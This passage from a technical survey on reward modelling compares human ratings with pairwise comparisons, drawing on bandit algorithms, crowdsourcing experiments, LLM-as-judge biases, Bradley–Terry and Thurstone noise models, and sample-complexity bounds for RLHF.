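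Part of this gain comes from choosing pairs well. When the whole budget went to comparisons, the pairs were random because there were no ratings to guide the choice. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) provides a fairer test because its method chooses every judgement based on the earlier ones, even when it is limited to comparisons.

The simulations use pools of 10 to 160 items, from which a decision-maker selects anywhere from one item to a tenth of the pool. A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that uses 1 unit of the budget and is right 75% of the time. A comparison uses 2 or 3 units and is right 85% of the time. The budget is only 4 units per item, so a pool of 40 items allows 160 ratings or, at 3 units each, 53 comparisons. The loss is the total value of the truly best items minus the total value of those selected.

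Goldberger and Rudi's method estimates a cut-off that separates the items worth selecting from the rest. It then values each possible judgement by how much it should reduce harmful uncertainty around the cut-off, divided by the judgement's price. Near the end of the budget, it switches to valuing each judgement by how much it would improve the selection if it were the last. This second rule works well at that stage, but earlier it often gets stuck, because one yes-or-no answer may be too weak to change which items are selected, and then every judgement appears worthless. In one example with 40 items, the switch came after 95% of the spending.

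Ratings also show how good the items are on average, which doesn't help identify the best ones. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty would therefore collect too many ratings. Goldberger and Rudi's first measure had this flaw, and they corrected it to ignore the average.

In the example with 40 items, the method spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating them on promising items. In the second half, it gradually switched to comparisons near the cut-off. Using only ratings made the loss 1.34 to 15.9 times as large. Using only comparisons was about as good as mixing when each comparison used 2 units of the budget. Raising this to 3 units increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both. A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the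 second, did worse than the flexible method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The two exceptions were within the simulation's margin of error.

### Learning while acting

In some applications, the main drawback of collecting a judgement is that someone may have to see a poor item. Suppose a company tests k versions of an assistant on its users. In every round, one user rates an answer from one version, and another compares answers from two versions. The company learns from both judgements, but users get worse answers whenever it tries a worse version.

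Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The total shortfall compared with always using the best version is the *regret*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study the case with both kinds of feedback, which they call rewards and duels. Let g_i be the gap in average rating between the best version and version i. Let q_i be the amount by which the best version's chance of beating version i exceeds 1/2. A rating of version i adds g_i to the rating regret, and a comparison adds the average q of the two versions to the comparison regret. The total is

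regret = α · (rating regret) + (1 − α) · (comparison regret),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative cost of the two kinds of exploration. Apart from requiring that the version with the higher average rating wins more than half of its comparisons, the model assumes no link between g_i and q_i.

Ruling out version i over T rounds takes about (log T)/g_i² ratings. Each adds αg_i to the regret, for a total of α(log T)/g_i. With comparisons against the best version, the corresponding total is (1 − α)(log T)/q_i. Wang and colleagues prove that evidence from the two sources adds up. Since their costs add up too, the cheapest plan uses whichever source costs less per unit of evidence. For any algorithm that performs well on all such problems, the regret is eventually at least of order

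log T · Σ min{α/g_i, (1 − α)/q_i},

where the sum runs over all versions except the best. This form assumes that the best version is the most efficient opponent for each of the others. The general bound allows a different opponent for each.

In their main simulation, the best version has an average rating of 0.86, the runner-up has 0.80, and the best wins 54% of comparisons between the two. The gap is therefore 0.06 for ratings and 0.04 for comparisons (54% minus 50%). With α = 0.5, the ratings term is 8.3 and the comparisons term is 12.5, so ratings are the more efficient way to rule out the runner-up. Above α = 0.6, comparisons are more efficient.

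The simpler of their two algorithms, *elimination fusion*, keeps one list of candidates for both kinds of feedback. In each round, it requests a rating of the candidate with the fewest ratings and a comparison of the pair with the fewest comparisons. It drops a version when the ratings show with high confidence that another is better, or when the comparisons show that it loses to another candidate more than half the time. Its regret is at most of order

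log T · Σ (αg_i + (1 − α)q_i) / max{g_i², q_i²/k}.

Sharing the list helps because a version found to be poor through either kind of feedback is dropped from both. But comparisons are spread over all pairs, which explains the division by k. With 16 versions, q_i must be more than four times g_i before comparisons improve this bound. The algorithm also explores with both kinds of feedback at once, so it incurs losses from both.

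*Decomposition fusion* explores with only one kind of feedback per round. It picks a version that needs more evidence, then draws at random between two actions:

- With probability (1 − α)²/(α² + (1 − α)²), it requests a rating of that version and compares the apparent best version with itself, which adds no regret if that version really is the best.
- Otherwise, it compares the uncertain version with a strong opponent, usually the apparent best, and requests a rating of the apparent best.

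The algorithm cannot simply choose the cheaper source for each version, because it does not know the gaps. The squares in the probability limit the cost of this ignorance. Write x = g_i/α and y = q_i/(1 − α). Exploring version i until either source has provided enough evidence then costs about

log T · (x + y) / max{x², y²},

which is at most 2(log T)/max{x, y}, or twice the cost of the cheaper source. The regret therefore matches the lower bound up to a constant, provided the best version is the most efficient opponent.

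If α = 0, ratings of poor versions add nothing to the regret. Decomposition fusion then explores only through ratings, and its regret stays below a constant however long it runs. The same holds for comparisons when α = 1. Elimination fusion cannot take advantage of this, and its regret keeps growing with log T.

Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms for 200,000 rounds with 16 versions and α = 0.5, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Elimination fusion had 81.3% less regret than separate elimination algorithms for ratings and comparisons. Decomposition fusion had about 1/41 as much regret as elimination fusion, and also had less regret than a pair of near-optimal algorithms that did not share information. Decomposition fusion's regret was highest at α = 0.5 and fell as α moved towards either extreme, as the theory predicts.

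A company may also have old ratings but be able to collect only new comparisons, or the reverse. *Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for both cases, which use the stored data to speed up learning from the live data.

The versions in Wang and colleagues' model have no features. Each has its own unknown average rating, and judging one gives no information about the average rating of a similar one. The regret grows with the number of versions, so these results show how to combine two kinds of feedback with low regret but do not address the curse of dimensionality.

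## How noisy human comparisons and ratings are

Whether comparisons are worth collecting depends on how often people get them wrong. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) use experimental evidence to reject the argument that ratings should always be better. According to that argument, a rating from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, whereas a comparison carries at most one. An analyst can also derive a comparison by subtracting one rating from another, but can't derive a rating from a comparison.

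### Why two ratings do not replace a comparison

The objection relies on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about the quantity behind the data. If a person compared two answers by silently rating each and picking the higher, the comparison would be a calculation on those two ratings. An analyst who had the ratings could then never do worse than one who had only the comparison.

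The reply is that people do not compare items by rating each one and subtracting. If they did, their comparisons would be wrong as often as those an analyst gets by subtracting their ratings. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each worker to give either ratings or comparisons. They then subtracted each worker's ratings of consecutive items to get implied comparisons, and counted a tie as half an error.

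| Task | Direct comparisons wrong | Implied comparisons wrong | Median time, comparison version | Median time, rating version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
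| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their percentages measure how often workers disagreed. Direct comparisons did better in every task except the taglines. With about 50 workers in each version, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gaps for circles and piano notes are too large to be chance. When people compare two items directly, they therefore do something more accurate than subtracting two ratings, at least for simple perceptual judgements.

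The times are less convincing than they look because they cover a whole task, not a single judgement. According to the 2014 paper, the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. If workers saw ten photographs as five pairs, they took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per rating, so comparisons would have saved time mainly because there were fewer of them.

### How much noise comparisons can have

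Having fewer errors is not enough to make comparisons the better choice, since each one still provides less information. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off for k items without features and n judgements in total. In their model, a rating is the item's true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. A comparison favours item A over item B when

w_A − w_B + noise > 0,

where w_A and w_B are the true values and the noise is normal with standard deviation τ. This is the *Thurstone model*, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. The analyst must know τ, which is what gives the estimated values a scale.

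With ratings, each item receives n/k judgements, so the average for one item has a variance of σ²k/n. Summing over all k items gives a squared error of σ²k²/n. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons also give a total error of order k²/n if the analyst compares all pairs equally often. Both errors therefore scale the same way with the number of items and the budget, so the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on σ, τ and the range of the values.

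Their bounds do not locate the break-even point. When the largest true value equals τ, the limits in the 2014 paper put the error from comparisons anywhere between 0.00002 and 10,000 times τ²k²/n. For items that are close in value compared with the noise, a direct calculation is more useful. One comparison is then worth as much as a numerical estimate of the difference with a noise variance of πτ²/2, and the total error is about

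0.79 · τ²k²/n.

Comparisons are better when this is less than σ²k²/n, that is, when τ is below about 1.13σ. If the values are far apart, the winner is nearly certain, so comparisons are less informative and τ must be even smaller.

If a person compared two items by rating each independently and subtracting, the noise in their comparisons (τ) would be √2 times the noise in a single rating (σ), or about 1.41σ. The lower error rate of direct comparisons shows only that τ is below 1.41σ. Shah and colleagues inferred in 2015 that τ was below σ, but corrected this in the published version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. If τ is between 1.13σ and 1.41σ, direct comparisons are more accurate than those implied by ratings, but ratings still give better estimates than the same number of direct comparisons.

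The error rates in the table give a rough estimate of τ. If the gaps between items are about normally distributed, τ is 0.5σ for circles, 0.8σ for piano notes, 1.0σ for ages, and 1.1σ to 1.2σ for spelling mistakes and city distances. Comparisons should then be clearly better than ratings for circles and notes, and about as good for spelling and distances.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the values themselves for three of the tasks, each time from the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each version. They scaled the true values so that the largest was 1. The last two columns below show the share of pairs in the wrong order, converted from their rank correlations.

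| Task | Squared error per item, comparisons | Squared error per item, ratings | Pairs in the wrong order, comparisons | Pairs in the wrong order, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 36% | 44% |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 23% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 24% | 35% |

The results for spelling and piano notes fit the calculation. For distances, comparisons halved the error, although the noise estimates predicted almost no difference. This may be partly because workers use different scales. A worker who doubles every distance still ranks them correctly, so the implied comparisons are all right, but the doubled ratings distort an average over several workers. The distance figures are also less certain than the others, because the 2014 paper reported 46% errors for implied comparisons and the later versions report 20%.

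Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise before choosing a format, by collecting a few judgements of each kind on items whose values are known. The pilot should test the averages of several people's ratings as well as the comparisons those ratings imply, because only the averages show differences in scale.

### Which pairs to compare

The k²/n rate also requires a sensible choice of pairs. If an analyst puts 100 items in a chain and compares only neighbours, the estimated difference between the two ends is a sum of 99 estimated differences, and their errors accumulate. Comparing every item with one fixed item avoids this, since any two items are then at most two comparisons apart.

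Shah and colleagues derived the rates below. The last column is calculated for 100 items of similar value and gives the number of comparisons needed to match the accuracy of comparing all pairs equally often.

| Pairs compared | Worst-case total error | Comparisons needed, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | k²/n | 1 |
| One item with each of the others | k²/n | 2 |
| Two separate groups, with a single pair linking them | Between k³/n and k⁴/n | 14 |
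| Neighbours in a ring | Between k³/n and k⁴/n | 17 |
| Neighbours in a chain | Between k³/n and k⁴/n | 34 |

The two-group case could easily arise by accident, for example if annotators compare answers within each of two batches but almost never between them. Almost all the error then comes from the one link between the groups, because every difference between them depends on it.

Comparing all pairs of 100 items takes at least 4,950 comparisons. An *expander*, a sparse network in which every group of items has many links to the rest, has the same k²/n rate with far fewer distinct pairs. Pairing each item with a few others at random usually produces an expander. In an experiment with 140 workers per task, Shah and colleagues tested five ways of choosing pairs in tasks about circles, ages and distances. As predicted, comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain gave the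 highest.

They also conjectured an exact formula for how the error depends on the choice of pairs. Lee and Courtade later proved one direction in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, with lower bounds that improve on the earlier ones for every choice of pairs. Asking people to pick the best of three or more items does not change the k²/n rate either, as long as the number of items shown stays fixed.

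### Estimating rental prices

The crowdsourcing tasks used at most 25 items and no features. Xu and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for a regression problem, predicting the nightly price of Airbnb listings in Seattle. Each listing had ten features, such as the number of bedrooms and the review score. Workers on Mechanical Turk either estimated the price of one listing or picked the more expensive of two. The training set had 357 listings with five price estimates each, and two workers compared each of 1,841 random pairs.

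| | Direct comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order by true price | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Disagreement between workers | 16.4% | 29.5% |
| Average time per judgement | 64 s | 63 s |

The figures for ratings in the first two rows refer to comparisons implied by the ratings. By the same conversion as before, an error of 31.3% for direct comparisons against 41.3% for implied ones gives a τ of about 0.6σ, well below the break-even point. A comparison took no longer than a rating, so in this task comparisons were a better use of time, even for estimating a fixed list.

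The disagreement figures exaggerate the difference between direct comparisons and ratings. Xu and colleagues counted how many judgements of a pair went against the majority, but only two workers compared each pair directly, so when they differed, one of them still counted as agreeing. If each worker departed from the common view 21% of the time, they would differ on 33% of pairs, and half of the judgements on those pairs would count as disagreement, which gives 16.4%. This problem barely affects the 29.5% for ratings, because the five ratings of each listing allow up to 25 implied comparisons per pair. The fairer figures are therefore probably 21% for direct comparisons and 29.5% for ratings.

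Xu and colleagues then predicted prices for 93 other listings. For the same total working time, Ranking-Regression clearly beat the best nearest-neighbour prediction from ratings alone when the target was the true price. The improvement was smaller when the target was workers' average guess. They plot these gains but give no summary number. CLR also beat standard linear regression on both targets. Its error stopped falling after about 50 comparisons, as expected with only ten weights to learn, so further money was better spent on ratings.

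Neither method could correct an error that the workers shared. Their average guess was $25 below the average true price. Comparisons contain no information about the general price level, and the ratings were too low on average, so more judgements of either kind from the same workers would not have removed this error, although a few true prices would have.

### Predicting ages from photographs

The other real-data experiment used a dataset of 7,591 photographs of people, with each person's true age and the average of about 38 guesses by crowd workers. Xu and colleagues used the true ages as ratings and ranked the photographs by the average guess. This imitates a situation in which privacy rules limit access to true ages but anyone can judge who looks older.

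With fewer than about 500 true ages, Ranking-Regression predicted better than the other nonparametric methods. The ranking still helped a little when the algorithm had the true age for every training photograph. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because age depends partly on things a photograph does not show, so true ages behave like noisy ratings of a person's appearance.

The ranking in this study came from averaging 38 independent guesses per photograph, not from people comparing photographs. Averaging that many guesses reduces their noise by a factor of about six, so the ranking was much more accurate than one built from a few individual comparisons per photograph. It also required about 154,000 numerical judgements for the 4,063 training photographs. The study is good evidence that an accurate order makes a small number of exact values more useful. It provides no evidence about the noise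 or cost of human comparisons, for which the rental-price study is a better guide.

### Modelling bias in both kinds of judgement

The $25 error in the rental prices is a simple kind of bias. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyse a more general kind. They assume that an answer with true value r receives an average rating of h(r), where h is an unknown increasing function. The ratings are also noisy, and the noise may depend on r. The goal is to use a fixed set of past judgements to choose the best answer to each prompt.

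In their main example, an answer with true value r, between 0 and 1, has an average rating of h(r) = r². Two answers with true values of 0 and 0.1 then have average ratings of 0 and 0.01. This gap is a tenth as large, so telling the answers apart takes 100 times as many ratings as it would if average ratings equaled true values. In general, the loss from choosing the wrong answer falls only as n^(-1/4) with n ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Ji and colleagues contrast this with comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true values, where the loss falls as n^(-1/2) and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

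Uncertainty about the noise can be even more harmful. A standard cautious algorithm lowers the estimated value of answers with few ratings by a margin that depends on the variance of the noise. If extreme ratings are more common than under normally distributed noise, this margin can be too small, and a poor answer that received a few high ratings by chance may then look best. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which the resulting loss does not shrink to zero, however much data there is.

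These results favour comparisons because they are unbiased in the model. Ji and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with annotators who use the biased value h(r) instead of r when comparing answers as well as when rating them. For two answers with biased values between 0 and 1 and ratings with noise variance σ², they find that the number of ratings needed is less than σ²/4 times the number of comparisons needed. A direct calculation for two nearly equal answers and normal noise gives a ratio of about σ². By either figure, fewer ratings than comparisons are needed if the standard deviation of the rating noise is smaller than the whole range of values.

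This theorem shows that the comparison format has no inherent advantage. It does not show that ratings are better in practice, because it assumes that comparisons are very noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with answers scored from 0 to 1, the best possible answer beats the worst possible one only 73% of the time, whereas workers who compared circles were right 94% of the time. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people are less biased and less uncertain when comparing than when rating, which only experiments can test.

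The bias also affects methods that combine ratings and comparisons. If annotators rate by h(r) and compare by r, the ratings and comparisons put items in the same order, so the distortion can't be detected from the data. Ranking-Regression would then estimate h(f) instead of f. It would still order new items correctly, but the differences between its scores would be wrong.

### People as judges of quality

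Answers from a language model have no true value to check judgements against, as a price or an age does, so researchers usually measure how far annotators agree. The best-controlled recent test used paintings instead of text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. Each of the three categories had five experts, who both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, with ties allowed.

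Agreement between the experts' rankings of the paintings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. Comparisons had higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective aspects. Comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements, so the larger number of comparisons collected (45,900, against 3,750 ratings) does not fully explain the difference.

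The ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points while estimating scores from the comparisons. With these fixed points, two estimation methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

There is less evidence about text, but it points the same way. Zhao and colleagues cite *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) for the finding that annotators agree more when they compare two translations side by side than when they mark errors in one at a time. They also cite work by Bansal and co-authors in which ratings and rankings from the same annotators contradicted each other on a substantial share of items. On those items, the ratings, the rankings or both must be wrong, and agreement between annotators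 cannot show which.

Even choosing the better of two answers can also take expertise and careful thought, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) identifies long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as such cases. An annotator who cannot follow the code may judge its style instead. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), qualified annotators who judged complex, high-quality answers were often inconsistent, for example preferring A to B and B to C but C to A.

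Human ratings can also be reliable. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the reliability of human ratings from 0 to 5 with a coefficient that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The coefficient was 0.899 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.930 for summaries. A clear task and a short scale may remove much of the noise that makes ratings look unreliable elsewhere.

### Language models as judges

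Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges, and the results for people may not hold for models. In the same 2026 study, language models matched people at rating how similar two sentences are, but their reliability was only 0.632 on the open-ended answers and 0.573 on the summaries. Their ratings were least reliable for the kind of judgement that reward models need.

Comparisons by language models have a different weakness, in that an answer's style sways them more than it sways ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers each of four models preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they rated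 each answer separately from 1 to 7.

In another test, models judged only how well two answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed them equally well. Separate ratings were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but direct comparisons were tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the models could choose a tie. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two answers, so when their quality is the same, the choice depends on style.

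Such errors all favour the same kind of answer, so more comparisons would not average them out. But the low figure for ratings shows stability, not accuracy. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, yet its ratings could not separate better answers from worse ones.

Ratings from language models tend to bunch together. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (October 2026) used a language model to judge conversations on many features, through both ratings and pairwise comparisons. The ratings needed a carefully defined scale, so that scores from separate requests were comparable, and an instruction to use the whole scale. Without that instruction, most ratings fell between 5 and 7 out of 10. However, rating took 2,400 requests and comparing took 32,000, partly because the model could rate a conversation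 on all the features in one request. Ratings can therefore be much cheaper than comparisons when a model is the judge, whereas the usual assumption is that comparisons are cheaper when people are.

### Why developers collect comparisons, and in what form

In 2017, Christiano and co-authors trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to choose between short video clips of their behaviour. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Developers of language models later adopted the same approach.

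Lambert's further reason is that people can often recognise the better of two answers long before they could write one as good. This explains why developers collect judgements as well as written examples, but it does not by itself favour comparisons over ratings, since people can also rate answers they could not have written.

Developers now collect judgements in several forms. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give a two-value rating. Image generators often let users pick one of several pictures. For mathematics or simple formatting instructions, a program can build pairs without an annotator by matching an answer that passes a check with one that fails. Companies rarely publish how they collect human judgements, so outsiders know little about the noise in the data behind current models.

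Annotators often report how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. For early versions of its Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no tie option. A comparison on this scale can carry up to three bits instead of one, which partly answers the objection that comparisons contain too little information. According to Lambert, however, most developers reduce these grades to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the extra information.

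## Recovering values from comparisons alone

A reward model that learns only from winners and losers still gives every answer a numerical score. During training it scores both answers in each comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted chance that the actual winner would win. The training algorithm adjusts the model to raise this chance across all the comparisons. Formally, it minimises the sum of

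log(1 + e^(−(r_winner − r_loser))),

where r_winner and r_loser are the model's scores for the two answers. No ratings enter the calculation.

### From preference rates to gaps

This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the amount of disagreement between annotators depends on the size of the difference. If they prefer answer A to answer B at a rate p, then

r_A − r_B = log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated difference between their values is log(73/27), or about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. Since the model uses only differences, comparisons determine the values only up to an added constant.

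Error-free comparisons could not show whether answer B in the earlier example was worth 8 or 2 when A was worth 9. Bradley–Terry comparisons can, because A would win 73% of the time if B was worth 8 and 99.9% of the time if B was worth 2. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this kind of noise reveals the size of differences as well as their direction. The noise also sets the unit in which values are measured. If B was worth 8 and annotators became half as noisy, A would win 88% of the time and the estimated gap would rise from 1 to 2, although neither answer had changed.

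Developers rarely have a preference rate for any single pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Each of its 130 models had taken part in more than 26,000 votes on average, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, so the reward model uses the answers' features to pool comparisons of similar answers.

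### How much the noise model contributes

Xu and colleagues thought it unnatural to recover values without ratings. An analyst can estimate the size of the gaps between values only by assuming how the error rate of a comparison depends on the gap, and a different assumption gives different estimates from the same data.

The Thurstone model is the obvious alternative to Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues derive both by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The result is Bradley–Terry if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, and Thurstone if it follows a normal distribution. They attribute the usual choice of Bradley–Terry to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. In the table, both models are scaled so that a 73% preference rate corresponds to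 a gap of 1 in value.

| Preference rate | Gap, Bradley–Terry | Gap, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| All but 1 in 22,000 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models differ mainly on lopsided pairs, where one answer wins most of the time. In principle, comparisons with a third answer can help tell the models apart. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and Thurstone predicts 99.5%. Distinguishing these two rates would take roughly 1,000 comparisons of A and C, far more than reward-model data contain for any pair.

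Other alternatives fit every possible frequency equally well. The Bradley–Terry formula can also be written as

P(A preferred to B) = u_A/(u_A + u_B), with u = e^r.

An annotator's errors may therefore depend on the difference between two values r or on the ratio between two values u. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, and A beats C 88% of the time. The values of A, B and C are then 2, 1 and 0 if errors depend on differences, and 7.4, 2.7 and 1 if they depend on ratios. On the first scale, always giving B is as good as giving A and C equally often, but on the second it is worse, with an average value of 2.7 rather than 4.2. More comparisons cannot show which scale is right, so the objection holds for any use that depends on the size of the gaps.

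A correct noise model matters less when a developer only wants to pick the best of several answers. Sun and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won without considering its opponent, and used the classifier's log-odds as the score. In simulations with 40,000 comparisons, they used each model to pick the best of 500 answers. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as the error rate rose. The simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry form, so a correct noise model did not always help.

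### The cost of large gaps

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, large gaps are hard to measure, because the information about their size comes from upsets, which become exponentially rarer as the gap grows. The last column below uses the standard large-sample formula.

| True gap | How often the worse answer wins | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
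| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |

If item A wins all of its 1,000 comparisons with item B, the gap between their values could be 10 points or 20. One rating of each item, with a noise of one point per rating, would measure the gap to within about 1.4 points.

Intermediate answers can reduce the number of comparisons needed. If nine other answers divide a gap of 10 into steps of 1, about 200 comparisons per step give the same accuracy, for a total of 2,000 instead of 88,000. A chain of comparisons is therefore a good design when the two ends are far apart in value, although it was a poor one for items of similar value. However, someone has to find or produce the intermediate answers.

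### Generating closer opponents

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing a number of comparisons exponential in R_max, the range of the rewards, by using a language model's ability to produce new answers during training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all earlier guarantees for methods that collect comparisons during training required exponentially many comparisons. Large reward ranges are realistic, since a question with one correct answer may have a preference rate close to 100%.

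Some of these methods compare an answer from the current model with one from the starting model. As training progresses, the current model wins almost every time, whether its answer is excellent or merely decent, and the results stop showing how to improve it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals:

1. The starting model serves as the first opponent.
2. The algorithm trains a model to beat the opponent as often as possible, with a bonus that encourages it to try answers that might have a high win rate.
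3. The trained model becomes the next opponent, and step 2 starts again.

The best possible answer would beat a weak opponent almost every time, so a model that nearly matches this win rate must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is strong enough that its answers are close in value to the new ones, and win rates are informative again. If an answer is at most one point better than the opponent's, its value falls short of the best answer's by at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

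The total number of comparisons is of order

d · R_max⁷/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the class of reward functions, where ε is the allowed shortfall in average value. This settles the question of whether exponential growth is unavoidable, but the bound itself is large. Without constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(R_max) only for ranges above about 22. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. And the algorithm finds a good policy without measuring the large gaps, so it does not recover the values of poor answers.

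In the experiments, a reward model stood in for the human judges. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. A separate test of the opponents shows the mechanism more clearly. Drawing both answers from the current model led to a final win rate of 91.2% against the starting model, and drawing one from the starting model led to 89.4%. The average rewards differed by 2.6 points, a gap that the win rates almost conceal. (The published table attaches the higher average to the second design, which contradicts the paper's text and main results, so the two entries are probably swapped.)

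The exponential factor is easy to reintroduce. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for pairs that differ in ways earlier comparisons have covered poorly. In theory, this bonus includes a factor of order e^S, where S is an upper bound on the length of the reward function's weight vector. The practical version replaces this factor with an estimate from past data.

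### Linear rewards

For a reward function that is linear in d fixed features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that n comparisons give a squared error of order

d/(γ²n).

Here γ is p(1 − p) at the most extreme preference rate p that the assumed range of rewards allows. The d/n factor matches the rate for ratings, but γ makes the bound grow exponentially with the largest reward gap. For a gap of 10, 1/γ² is about 485 million. The direct calculation above gives a factor of only 1/γ, so the bound probably overstates the error.

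This error reflects only the kinds of difference that appear in the compared pairs. If annotators have rarely seen an answer, its score may be far too high by chance, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which this policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. If the policy is made more cautious by lowering the scores of poorly covered answers, its loss shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives similar protection.

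The same paper covers rankings of several answers to one prompt. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this also works, although fitting the probability of the whole ranking makes better use of large samples.

### Deep networks and the curse of dimensionality

Two 2025 papers drop the linear assumption and analyse deep networks. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a squared error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), apart from logarithms and constants. The rate of Sun and colleagues depends on how often the data contain lopsided pairs. If the share of pairs with an upset rate below t is at most of order t^a, their rate is

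n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s+d)).

This bounds the error in predicted preferences. Converting it to an error in reward gaps adds a factor that grows as preference rates approach 0 or 100%. Ignoring such factors, the requirements for a Lipschitz function of ten features and a squared error of 0.01 are:

| Data and assumptions | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Ratings, any Lipschitz function | 10^12 |
| Comparisons, Luo and colleagues | 10^24 |
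| Comparisons, Sun and colleagues, a = 0 | 10^22 |
| Comparisons, Sun and colleagues, a = 1 | 10^12 |
| Comparisons, linear function | 1,000 |

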